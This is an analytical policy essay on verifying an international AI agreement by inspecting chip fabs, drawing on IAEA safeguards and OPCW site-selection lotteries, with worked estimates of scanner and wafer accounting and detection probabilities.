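Inspectors would not need to count the scanners often. A stolen scanner is useless without a cleanroom, a power supply, engineers and hundreds of other machines. Installing it in a finished plant would take months, and building a new plant would take years. The IAEA checks nuclear material less often when it would take longer to convert into a weapon, and the same reasoning would justify counting scanners once or twice a year.

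DUV scanners would take more work to track because there are thousands of them, Nikon makes them too, and companies trade them second-hand. One missing DUV scanner also matters less, so inspectors could reasonably check only a sample.

Wafers resemble uranium gas more closely, because they flow through the plant continuously and leave it in small containers. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month fills 800 standard carriers. If a company labeled eight of them as phone chips when they held AI processors, inspectors would have to open and test 201 carriers that month for a 90% chance of opening at least one of the eight. If the company never recorded the eight carriers at all, they would be the equivalent of undeclared uranium at an enrichment plant, and sampling declared carriers would not find them. To detect them, inspectors could check output against deliveries of blank wafers and fit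 each scanner with a sealed counter.

### Baker's paper and calls for an "IAEA for AI"

Mauricio Baker of Stanford University made an early and detailed attempt to apply nuclear experience to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure, though some violations may have gone undetected. Weaker predecessors did fail, including a form of IAEA safeguards that concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones.

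Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments overcame in the nuclear case. One preparation is to develop chip inspections that protect users' data. The other is to start with a small, incomplete system and expand it when governments want more. IAEA safeguards grew this way, from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a country.

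The paper supports the IAEA model for fabs only indirectly, because it is mainly about chips in data centres, with verification mechanisms built into the hardware. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation, and chips have neither advantage. Serial numbers partly make up for this. The IAEA already uses them for fuel assemblies, and some American-Soviet treaties used them for missiles.

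Inspectors might be able to monitor a fab from outside, using an arrangement from another of Baker's examples. At three missile assembly sites, the United States and the Soviet Union each had the right to post 30 monitors outside the other's plant. The monitors guarded the perimeter and inspected anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile. At a fab, the same arrangement would catch a scanner being taken out, but it would be nearly useless for catching a carrier of wafers.

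The many people who have called for an "IAEA for AI" mean different things by it. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits, but its inspections would cover AI developers, not chip factories. A month later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, praised the IAEA mainly as a body of experts with limited regulatory powers. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he described an institution for international coordination and quick response to new developments more than an inspectorate.

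Wasil, Reed and colleagues include fab inspections among the ten verification methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The inspections would establish how many chips a fab makes and whether they follow the rules. The researchers want warning signs to be "early and reliable", meaning that the signs appear before a cheat gains a meaningful advantage and that inspectors are very likely to notice them. These criteria correspond to the IAEA's timeliness goal and detection probability, but without numerical values. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose inspecting advanced fabs, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would monitor chip production and track new AI chips from the factory to registered data centres.

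### What would count as a significant quantity of chips

The IAEA's method depends on the significant quantity, and chips have no agreed equivalent. Physics sets a rough minimum amount of nuclear material for a bomb, but computing power has no such threshold because every extra chip makes an AI developer slightly more capable. Chips also get faster, and developers keep finding ways to train the same system with less computing power. A sceptic can fairly say that using the IAEA's formulas without an equivalent quantity would produce figures that look precise but have no sound basis.

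One reply is that the nuclear figures are themselves uncertain. The IAEA calls them approximate, and since the 1990s some American critics have argued that they are several times too high for a country with good weapon designers. Inspectors have still been able to plan around them for decades because governments agreed to use them. On this view, agreement among governments would matter more for a chip figure than a basis in physics.

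Negotiators could also calculate a figure from what the agreement forbids. Suppose it banned unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia processor that many companies used for training in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that. Over 90 days, one chip would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations, so a forbidden run would need some 32,000 chips. At sixty chips to a wafer, that is about 530 wafers, or 22 carriers. A fab that hid 1% of its 20,000 wafers a month would need nearly three months to collect enough, and the buyer would need time to install the chips and three more months to use them. A check every three months would probably catch the diversion before the run had finished.

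Whether fab inspections could detect a significant diversion depends heavily on the agreement's monitoring threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips are about a quarter of one wafer, and no plausible fab inspection would detect their absence. An agreement that strict would have to depend on controls outside the fab.

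The figure would also go out of date. A processor two and a half times as fast would cut it from 32,000 to about 13,000, and better training methods would cut it further. Baker says that a computing threshold should ideally change as algorithms improve. Treaty members are slow to make such changes. Members of the CWC first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. The parties to a chip agreement would have to let a technical body revise the figure without a new negotiation each time.

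The objection is much weaker for EUV scanners. A scanner that handles 150 wafers an hour, runs three-quarters of the time and prints twenty layers on each wafer can support about 4,000 wafers a month. In a fully equipped fab, those wafers would hold about 240,000 large processors before subtracting defective ones, several times the number in the example above. The parties could agree to treat one scanner as significant.

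The harder problem is the diversion of legal chips. Companies sell millions of AI processors a year, so a government that wanted 32,000 for a forbidden training run could take them from a declared data centre without involving a fab. The IAEA deals with the same problem by following uranium from the enrichment plant to the fuel factory and the reactor, with a separate material balance at each. An agreement that applied this method to chips would have to follow them after they left the fab. Scanners normally stay in place for years, so negotiators could apply the method to them from the start, with a significant quantity of one scanner and a full count every six or twelve months.

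## The case for combining the two, and the case against both

An agreement could set different rules for different fabs. Inspectors could count every scanner at the few fabs that make the most advanced chips, as the IAEA would, and visit the rest only occasionally, as the OPCW does. Both organisations already mix strict and light inspections. The OPCW treats a Schedule 1 facility much more strictly than an ordinary chemical plant. The IAEA varies its effort by type of plant and also by country, which has caused more trouble.

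### Why the IAEA inspects some countries less

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors assessed each plant separately and concentrated on the nuclear material that governments had declared. That year the discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq exposed the weakness of this method. The IAEA then began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole (Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Arms Control Association, 2014). In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

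With this access, the IAEA can sometimes reach the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use and that none is hidden. It reviews the conclusion every year. A country that earns it can move to "integrated safeguards", under which the IAEA combines its ordinary inspection rights with those in the Additional Protocol and drops visits that add little. For example, spent fuel from a power reactor that runs on low enriched uranium contains plutonium, but a country has to separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant before it can use it in a bomb. Once the IAEA is satisfied that the country has no secret reprocessing, it can inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times.

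The state-level approach applies this reasoning to a country's whole nuclear industry. IAEA staff list the technically plausible routes by which the country could obtain bomb material and estimate how long each would take. One route might start with spent fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing in the shielded cell of a research reactor, and end with plutonium metal. The staff set an objective for each step, such as detecting the removal of the fuel, and choose inspections to meet it. They treat a route as near-term if it would take two years or less and as long-term if five years or more. Short routes that involve highly enriched uranium or the misuse of an enrichment plant get the most inspection. An enrichment plant can therefore stay under close watch while a reactor in the same country gets fewer visits.

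By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries. It reported that the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. Many of these countries already had integrated safeguards, so the larger reductions had probably come earlier.

### The dispute over treating countries differently

In 2012 Russia, which had supported the earlier reforms, challenged the state-level approach. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) reported that Russia called the approach discriminatory and that Argentina and Brazil were at odds with the IAEA. Several governments feared that IAEA staff would make political judgments about countries, and objected that the staff were acting without the board's approval. Carnegie Endowment (2014) noted that some governments were unsure whether "integrated safeguards" and "state-level concept"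 meant the same thing, and doubted that the IAEA could check all the information it would need.

After six technical meetings with governments in 2014, the IAEA gave assurances in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that inspectors would gain no new rights, that the same procedures would apply to every country with the same type of agreement, and that accounting for declared material would stay at the core of the system. Berdennikov, speaking for Russia that year, welcomed the assurance that staff would analyse routes to nuclear material but not the design of weapons. Tensions seem to have eased since then, as experts from Russia and Brazil were among those who helped the IAEA standardise its time estimates.

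Rockwood thought some critics threatened more than the new approach. These critics accepted that the IAEA could follow up signs of secret nuclear work but denied that it had a right to look for them. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, had answered this idea in 1995 with the story of someone who searches for a lost key under a street lamp because looking is easier there.

The dispute suggests that a chip agreement should sort fabs by a written rule about their equipment and leave inspectors little room to judge governments. But the IAEA reduced its visits to reactors only after it had gained confidence that the country had no secret reprocessing, whereas a chip agreement would offer light visits to older fabs from the start, without first gaining similar confidence. Supporters of a combination can reply that an old fab cannot make advanced chips without better scanners, even if inspectors rarely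 visit, so reliable accounting of scanners would provide the confidence that the IAEA gets from ruling out secret reprocessing.

### What a combined system might look like

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement covered 330 fabs, 30 of which had EUV scanners. Inspectors would visit each of the 30 every three months, check every EUV scanner by serial number and compare production records with deliveries of blank wafers. The other 300 would declare their scanners and output once a year, and the inspectorate would choose 30 of them by lottery each year for a visit. A fab with many capable DUV scanners would be more likely to be chosen, and every fab would stay in the lottery after a visit, so none could be sure of a year without one. Any fab that installed an EUV scanner would join the first group. Inspectors would make 150 visits a year, fewer than the 200 that the OPCW made to industrial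 sites in 2024.

Some published proposals come close to this. In a 2024 survey of ten verification methods, Wasil and colleagues suggest both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring for fabs. They cite the OPCW as a precedent and note that it inspects more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous, but they don't sort fabs into classes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a draft agreement with two tiers for computers. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, while smaller ones could stay outside the declared facilities. The draft also borrows challenge inspections from the chemical treaty.

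The hardest part of a combined system would be deciding which fabs belong in the strict group. Export controls have kept ASML from selling EUV scanners to China, but SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips with DUV scanners by printing the finest layers in several passes. If the strict group included only fabs with EUV scanners, the strictest checks would fall on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and SMIC's best fab might go years without a visit. The United States would hardly accept that. Negotiators could instead apply the strict checks to any fab with more than a set number of the most precise DUV scanners. This would bring in some fabs that make only ordinary chips, but inspectors would not have to decide which governments they trust.

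Taiwan's status is another reason for negotiators to borrow from the IAEA. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is not a party to the CWC, and the OPCW doesn't inspect its chemical plants. A system that copied only the OPCW would therefore have no precedent for inspections there. The IAEA does inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants, under a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

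### Following the chips after they leave the fab

Inspectors at a fab can find out how many chips it makes, but not how the chips are used. Wasil and colleagues designed their survey around two violations, forbidden training runs and undeclared data centres, and both happen after the chips have left the fab. At a data centre, inspectors could check serial numbers against a register and read activity logs, if the chips kept them.

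The draft agreement focuses mostly on this. Within 120 days of its start, governments would have to move every large cluster into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips, then update it every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues also explain why tracking new chips would not be enough. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and even a perfect system of fab inspections would miss every chip sold before it began. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so these older chips would matter even as their share of the total shrank.

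Their limits on training make fab inspections look even weaker. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the earlier example of 32,000 H100s. A forbidden run would therefore need only about 320 chips, which could be cut from fewer than six wafers.

Supporters of fab inspections reasonably reply that if nobody knows how many chips the fabs have made, an owner can leave some off the register without creating a discrepancy. There are also far fewer advanced fabs than data centres. The draft agreement relies on the small number of companies in the chip supply chain to stop anyone smuggling new chips past the monitors, and its technical body would have one division for both chip tracking and "manufacturing safeguards". It doesn't treat fabs and data centres as alternatives. On this view, inspectors would visit a fab mainly to establish how many AI chips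 left it and where they went, which is a narrower job than checking everything it makes.

### Features built into the chip

Chips might eventually do some of the inspectors' work. Wasil and colleagues describe one feature that reports a chip's location and another that detects and reports forbidden use. Their closest precedent for the second is a line of Nvidia graphics cards from 2021, whose software detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down. The precedent is not encouraging, because by mid-2022 miners had software that bypassed the limit completely, and a government would have more resources and a stronger motive than the miners. The survey lists altered software, altered hardware and false location signals among the ways to cheat, and it notes that chips already in use lack both features.

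Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors physical access to the chips, and hope that tamper-resistant features will later reduce the number of inspections. They consider remote checks too immature to rely on, partly because an owner who has hidden a chip could refuse to update its software.

If such features did work, inspectors would have a new reason to visit fabs, because someone would have to confirm that manufacturers were building them in. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine a sample of chips, perhaps partway through production. The OPCW's one-day visit might suit this task, provided inspectors could choose the sample and had a laboratory that chipmakers trusted.

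### Evidence from outside the fence

Governments can collect some evidence without anyone's permission. Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, and infrared sensors can detect the heat from large groups of chips. Customs records show where machines and materials go. ASML's records may be the most useful, since its engineers install and maintain its EUV scanners and would know if a customer stopped asking for service. Those records change whenever a machine moves, so they can be more current than an inspector's count, which may be a year old.

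With their servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone monitoring the power grid. A cluster of 320 would draw less than half a megawatt and could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building.

These methods also work better for computers than for fabs. Wasil and colleagues list chip factories among what satellites could detect, but they explain the method only for data centres. A satellite image may show that a fab is running, but not whether it is making phone chips or AI processors. Customs data would miss a scanner that a country built itself, and the survey lists making chips locally as a way to evade customs checks. For EUV scanners, though, the critics are probably right that a visit would add little to ASML's records, as long as ASML remains the only supplier and other governments trust what it tells them. A visit would still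 let China, for example, check the records of a company that has had to obey American and Dutch export controls.

The IAEA already uses satellite images to plan its inspections, so outside evidence and visits can support each other. A chip agreement could use customs and supplier data to choose which fabs to visit, but the dispute over the IAEA's state-level approach suggests that governments would want to know where the data came from.

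### The military value of chips

A more basic doubt about both models is whether powerful countries would agree to them. By the time negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, the largest owners of chemical weapons no longer valued them much. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The effects of gas depend on the weather, well-equipped troops can protect themselves from it, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter attack. Advanced chips, by contrast, matter a great deal to the United States and China. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, largely because of their military uses, and companies in both countries are spending heavily on them.

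Scher and colleagues partly concede the point. They expect economically and militarily powerful countries to join an agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests, and they judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They think this would change if leaders came to believe in the danger.

The United States and the Soviet Union valued their long-range missiles more than almost any other weapon, yet they let each other's inspectors count them. The first START treaty led to hundreds of inspections within a few years, and its successor, New START, allowed each side 18 a year. Each government accepted inspectors because it wanted limits on the other's missiles. If the United States and China came to fear each other's AI systems in the same way, the military value of chips would become a reason to inspect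 them. But those treaties covered government-owned weapons, so they don't show that a government would open hundreds of private factories to a rival.

Military value is a bigger problem for the IAEA model than for the OPCW model. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only through voluntary agreements, at facilities that the IAEA selects from those they offer. The United States and China, which matter most to a chip agreement, have therefore never had to accept at home the intensive regime they would be copying. But both already admit OPCW inspectors to their private chemical plants, under the same rules as every other party to the CWC.

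Supporters of the OPCW model, the IAEA model, a combination and neither still disagree on four points:

- How often inspectors should visit a fab, and whether long gaps between visits are acceptable.
- What inspectors can establish during a visit, especially about the number and type of chips a fab makes.
- How anyone would find a fab that a government had not declared.
- How much money and how many trained inspectors each system would need, compared with spending the same effort on data centres.

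## How the OPCW chooses plants and how often a plant is visited

In 2024 the OPCW inspected 137 of the 4,441 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) that were open to inspection, or about 3%. If it kept to that rate and took the sites in turn, it would inspect each one about once every 32 years. The treaty requires the OPCW to choose these sites at random, so no company can rule out a visit next year. But an unweighted draw would send many teams to plants of little use to a weapons programme. The OPCW therefore weights the lottery, giving every site some chance of selection and trying to give the more worrying ones a better chance.

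The OPCW's own reviews show that the weighting only partly works. Weighting would also matter less for chip factories, because inspectors who made 200 visits a year could see all 400 fabs in two years without choosing them at random.

### Origins of the lottery

According to Gulay and Forman, when OCPF inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country, giving every country the same chance, and then drew a site within it. A country's only plant was therefore a thousand times as likely to be visited as a plant in a country with a thousand. Since 2008 the OPCW has drawn sites directly, with weights for the country and for the site. The current version of this method took effect in January 2012, and its formulas are in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011).

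The treaty lists three things that should affect this lottery: a fair spread across countries, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from governments. Governments had not agreed on how to use their proposals, so the OPCW left them out and called the method "interim", a word it was still using in 2023. The disagreement isn't surprising, since a proposal to inspect a plant in a rival country is close to an accusation. Negotiators of a chip agreement would do well to settle the selection rule before the first inspection, because they may not be able to settle it later.

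Once a year, usually around the start of November, the OPCW draws the plants it will inspect the following year. Staff first check the declarations, run simulations and correct errors. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. If a government declares late, its new sites may miss the draw, or the OPCW may have to rely on old information.

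### Scoring a site

Each OCPF gets an A15 score, which estimates how relevant it is to the treaty:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Production units on the site that make unlisted discrete organic chemicals | The number of units |
| M | The site's yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, otherwise 1 |
| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
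| P | Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if any unit makes them, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | Years since that inspection divided by 10, or 1 if there was none in the past ten years |

The product groups follow the UN's classification of traded goods. Medicines and pesticides score 7, as does a group that includes organic compounds of phosphorus and sulfur. Nerve agents are chemically related to some common insecticides. Most plastics score 3. Alcohols, dyes, soap and fertiliser score 1. Explosives also score 1, because the score reflects how close a plant's chemistry is to making poisons. The OPCW revised the groupings in 2011 to match what inspectors had found at plants.

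A site that makes 50,000 tonnes a year gets the same value for M, 1, as a site that makes 500. This is probably because very large plants tend to make one bulk product on equipment that is hard to use for anything else, whereas mid-sized plants often switch between products. The scoring does create a strange incentive, since raising output from 9,900 to 10,100 tonnes would cut a site's score by two-thirds.

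A never-inspected site with two production units that makes 5,000 tonnes of pesticides a year, some of them containing phosphorus, scores 2^1.5 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or about 416. A large urea plant with one unit scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If inspectors had visited the pesticide site three years earlier, A would be 0.3 and its score would fall to about 125.

In its reviews, the OPCW treats a score of 100 or more as high relevance and a score below 10 as low. A never-inspected site with a single unit reaches 100 only if M, G and P are all at their maximum, which gives 147. A site can also reach 100 just by having many units, since 22 units of the simplest kind score 103. Such a site might not be especially dangerous, but it would have many places to hide a violation.

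The OPCW designed the score so that governments would not have to declare anything new, so the score omits some of what inspectors most want to know when they arrive, such as whether the equipment is multipurpose and whether the vessels resist corrosion. A fab score could avoid this weakness if each fab's list of scanners gave the model as well as the serial number, because the model largely determines how fine a pattern a scanner can print.

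### Four pools

The OPCW uses the score mainly to sort sites into pools. It ranks the never-inspected sites within each country by score and divides them into thirds, with the highest scores in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the lowest in pool C. It then merges all the countries' A pools into one, and does the same with B and C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

The OPCW first decides what share of the year's visits will be repeats from pool D. The share was 5% from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20% by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The OPCW approved 169 OCPF visits for 2015, of which 34 were repeats. That left 135 first visits: about 115 from pool A, 13 from pool B and 7 from pool C. Pools A and C are roughly the same size, so the average site in pool A is about 17 times as likely to get a visit as the average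 site in pool C.

Those few visits to pool C are meant as a deterrent. The formula is public, so a government could work out which of its plants score lowest and put secret work there. Inspectors would be much less likely to visit such a plant than a pesticide plant, but the government could not be certain that they would stay away.

Because plants are ranked within each country, a low-scoring plant can be placed in pool A if the other plants in its country score even lower. In the 2022 selection, 14% of the sites in pool A had scores below 10.

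### Balancing countries

Within each pool, the OPCW gives every country two kinds of points:

geographic points = 1 + ½ × √(number of the country's sites in the pool)

technical points = 1 + ½ × √(sum of those sites' A15 scores)

The square roots give countries with fewer sites more geographic points per site. A country with 4 sites in a pool gets 2 points, or 0.5 per site, while a country with 400 sites gets 11 points, or 0.0275 per site.

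The OPCW then works out each country's share of all the geographic points in the pool and its share of all the technical points. The average of the two shares is the country's chance in each draw. Within the country, the OPCW divides the geographic part equally among the sites and the technical part in proportion to their scores. Suppose a pool held only these two countries and every site in it scored 25:

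| | Country with 4 sites | Country with 400 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic points | 2 | 11 |
| Share of geographic points | 15% | 85% |
| Technical points | 6 | 51 |
| Share of technical points | 11% | 89% |
| Country's chance in each draw | 13% | 87% |
| Each site's chance in each draw | 3.2% | 0.22% |

The small country has 1% of the sites but gets 13% of the draws, so each of its sites is about 15 times as likely to be visited as an identical site in the large country.

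There is a reasonable case for this, because a secret weapons programme might need only one plant, and that plant could be anywhere. If the OPCW allocated visits in proportion to the number of sites, a country with a single OCPF could expect one visit every 32 years at the 2024 rate. Under the OPCW's guidelines, which Gulay and Forman summarise, no country with inspectable sites should go more than about eight years without an industry inspection of some kind, though there is no such limit for an individual plant. At least half of these countries, and preferably 60%, should receive an industry inspection each year.

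The case for geographic points is weaker for fabs. Under the same formula, a country with 100 fabs in a pool would get 6 geographic points, or 0.06 per fab, about an eighth of what each fab would get in a country with 4. Yet chip production is concentrated in a handful of places, which an agreement would most need to watch. Countries with few fabs wouldn't need the extra points either. With 200 visits a year to 400 fabs, a country with 4 fabs could expect two visits a year from a plain random draw.

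### How well the weighting works

The OPCW's most recent public review of the lottery appears to be its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), which covers the sites selected for 2022, although governments discussed the lottery's performance again in 2024. High-relevance sites made up 22% of all inspectable OCPFs but accounted for 40% of the planned visits, so a high-relevance site was about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as any other site.

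The effect is real but smaller than the OPCW had hoped. Its 2011 simulations suggested that 54% of visits would go to high-relevance sites. The OPCW's earlier reviews of the same title, published in 2020, 2021 and 2022, give figures for the preceding years.

| Inspection year | High-relevance share of sites | High-relevance share of visits | Countries selected for an OCPF visit |
|---|---|---|---|
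| 2019 | 16% | 31% | 37 |
| 2020 | 22% | 33% | 46 |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | 40 |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% | 41 |

Only the 2019 row describes actual visits. The other rows describe the sites that the lottery selected, because the pandemic stopped most visits. Inspectors made 55 of the 169 OCPF visits planned for 2020 and 38 of the 162 planned for 2021, so in 2021 they reached less than 1% of inspectable OCPFs. The 2022 budget covered only 110 visits, but the OPCW assessed a selection of 162 to keep the comparison fair.

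Once the OPCW has sorted sites into pools, their scores hardly affect which ones it visits. In the 2022 selection, sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of pool A but received 25% of its planned visits, while sites scoring 100 or more made up 37% of the pool and received 42%. A site scoring below 10 was therefore about one and a half times as likely to get a visit as one scoring 100 or more.

The OPCW describes the result more mildly, saying the score has "little to no impact" within a pool, and doesn't give a cause. The square-root rule is probably the cause. A low-scoring site can only be in pool A if its country has little else to put there, and many such countries have few sites, so each site has a good chance of being chosen. A pesticide plant that scores 416 in a country with 300 other sites in the pool has a high score but gets very little of its country's geographic share.

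In 2020, the OPCW said its site-selection method only "partially" met its goals and recommended improvements. In 2021, it said the method met its goals, but still wanted the probabilities "optimised" to pick out the most relevant sites within each pool. It repeated the finding in its 2022 and 2023 reviews, but no longer asked for that change.

If negotiators of a chip agreement wanted a fab's score to determine its chance of inspection, they could leave out the country points and make that chance proportional to the score. A fab with twenty capable scanners would then be ten times as likely to be inspected as a fab with two. The negotiators would have to accept far more inspections in some countries than in others.

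### Changes since 2012

The OPCW has changed how it randomly selects sites several times. Since 2014, it has counted a mixed site, one that falls under more than one class, as already inspected if a team has visited under the rules for another class. This makes a mixed site that has had a Schedule 2 inspection less likely to get a separate OCPF inspection soon afterwards.

In 2019 the OPCW made changes in response to complaints from governments about repeat visits to the same plants. From 2020 on, the average gap between visits to a repeat site was much longer, although a recently inspected site can still be selected again. The number of countries selected for OCPF visits, which had been falling since 2016, jumped from 37 to 46. The OPCW warned at the time that this wider spread was unlikely to last, and it didn't. Across all classes of industry inspection, the plans covered 61% of countries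 with inspectable sites in 2020, 56% in 2021 and 53% in 2022.

The OPCW is running out of sites it has never visited in most of the world because it gives them priority, and this slower change may matter more. By 2022, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had no or almost no uninspected OPCFs left, and another 15 were a few years from the same position. Only four or five countries will still have large numbers of them. High-relevance sites are leaving the uninspected pools faster than others because the OPCW picks them more often.

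There are only a few hundred fabs, so a chip inspectorate making 200 visits a year could reach this point in two years. Once it had visited every fab, pools A, B and C would hold only new ones, and selection would depend almost entirely on the rules for repeat visits, which get much less attention in the chemical lottery. The A factor would also need changing, because it takes ten years to recover fully after a visit. That is sensible for a chemical site that may wait decades for its next visit, but far too long for a fab that inspectors expect to visit every other year.

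### The yearly cap on each country

The treaty also limits how many visits a country must accept. In a calendar year, no country has to take more than this number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections combined:

3 + 5% of its declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, or 20, whichever is lower

No OCPF can receive more than two inspections a year. A country with 100 declared sites can receive at most 8 inspections a year, and a country with 340 or more can receive at most 20. When the lottery selects more sites in a country than its limit allows, the OPCW gives the surplus inspections to the next sites on the list in other countries.

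The cap reduces coverage most in the countries with the most plants. In the 2022 selection, the country with the most uninspected OCPFs had up to 350 in each of the three pools, or about 1,050 in all. At 20 visits a year, each to a new site, inspectors would need more than 50 years to visit them all. Asia had 59% of the world's inspectable OCPFs but only 51% of the visits planned for 2022, while Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and 8% of the visits. The square-root rule explains part of this gap, and the cap probably explains most of the rest.

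The cap will also limit how the OPCW can use its inspectors as other countries run out of uninspected sites. If only five countries had uninspected sites left, the OPCW could make at most 100 first visits a year, even if it had the staff for more.

A chip agreement that copied this rule would lose much of the advantage of having fewer sites. A country with 100 fabs would receive at most 8 visits a year, or 8% of its fabs. If 400 fabs were spread across 20 countries, the cap would be 80 visits a year worldwide (3 per country, plus 5% of 400), even if the inspectorate had enough staff for 200.

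Governments would still want some limit, because without one a rival could use inspections to harass their companies. The limit of two visits a year to any site would suit fabs without changes. For the national limit, replacing 5% with 50% and dropping the maximum of 20 would allow 53 visits a year in a country with 100 fabs. That would be hard to ask of China or the United States, which each now accept at most 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF visits a year. The terms for Schedule 2 sites are the better precedent, since the national limit doesn't apply to them.

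### Visit rates

In 2015 the OPCW planned 169 OCPF visits, when 4,278 OCPFs were inspectable, a visit rate of 4%. The rate has since fallen to 3%, mostly because the OPCW now makes fewer OCPF visits and partly because there are more sites. The other classes have very different rates. The last column shows the average time between visits to a plant if the OPCW kept to its 2024 numbers and spread the visits evenly.

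| Class | Inspectable sites | Sites visited in 2024 | Visit rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 37 years |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 32 years |

Schedule 3 sites now have the lowest inspection rate, even though they make chemicals that armies have used as weapons. Governments choose to give them a small share of the visits when they approve the OPCW's budget, which divides the year's inspections among the classes.

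The actual time between inspections varies widely around these averages. Inspectors may visit an OCPF in a small country several times and a similar one in a large country not at all.

### The chance of catching a violation

A low visit rate is not necessarily a failure. A government that is thinking of cheating cares about its chance of getting caught, and a violation that goes on for years gives inspectors several chances. Let f be the visit rate, d the chance that a visit to a cheating site notices the violation, and T the number of years the violation lasts. In any one year the chance of detection is f × d, so over the whole period it is:

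1 − (1 − fd)^T

If a visit has a 50% chance of noticing a violation, the 2015 visit rate of 4% a year gives a chance of detection over five years of 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. At the 2024 rate it is about 7%. If high-relevance sites still receive 40% of the visits, as in the 2022 selection, their own visit rate is between 5 and 6% a year, and the five-year chance of detecting a violation at one of them is about 13%. The system of scores and pools therefore raises the chance from about 7% to about 13% at the sites where it helps most.

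Now suppose the same inspectorate made 200 visits a year to 400 fabs, and each visit still had a 50% chance of detecting a violation. The visit rate would be 50%, and the chance of detection over five years would be 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. The chance is higher only because there are fewer sites to visit.

The value of d is a guess, and it depends on what inspectors can learn in a day or two on site. The table shows the chance of detection over five years for a range of values of d.

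| Visit rate | d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (OCPFs in 2024) | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 8% (a country with 100 fabs under the OPCW's cap) | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| 20% (80 visits to 400 fabs) | 18% | 41% | 63% |
| 50% (200 visits to 400 fabs) | 41% | 76% | 95% |
| 100% (every fab once a year) | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

Even near-perfect inspections would catch only about one violation in eight at chemical plants, while poor inspections would catch two in five if inspectors made 200 visits to 400 fabs. The OPCW's 3% therefore reflects the size of the chemical industry and does not prove that its model is too weak for chips.

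The formula rests on assumptions that favour the inspectors. It treats each year's draw as independent of the last, whereas the OPCW deliberately makes a second visit less likely. Spacing out visits need not lower the chance of detection, however. If inspectors visited half the fabs one year and the other half the next, each fab would get two or three visits in five years, and the average chance of detection would be about 81%, slightly better than with independent draws. But a fab that had just been visited would know it was safe until the following year, so it would make sense to rotate most visits and keep some for a lottery that includes every fab.

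It also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation, which is harder to defend. A company that fools one team will probably fool the next in the same way. Suppose that half of all cheats had a method that no visit could expose, and that any visit would catch the other half. A single visit would still have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, but more visits would not raise that chance. If the weakness is in the inspection method, improving the method would help more than adding visits.

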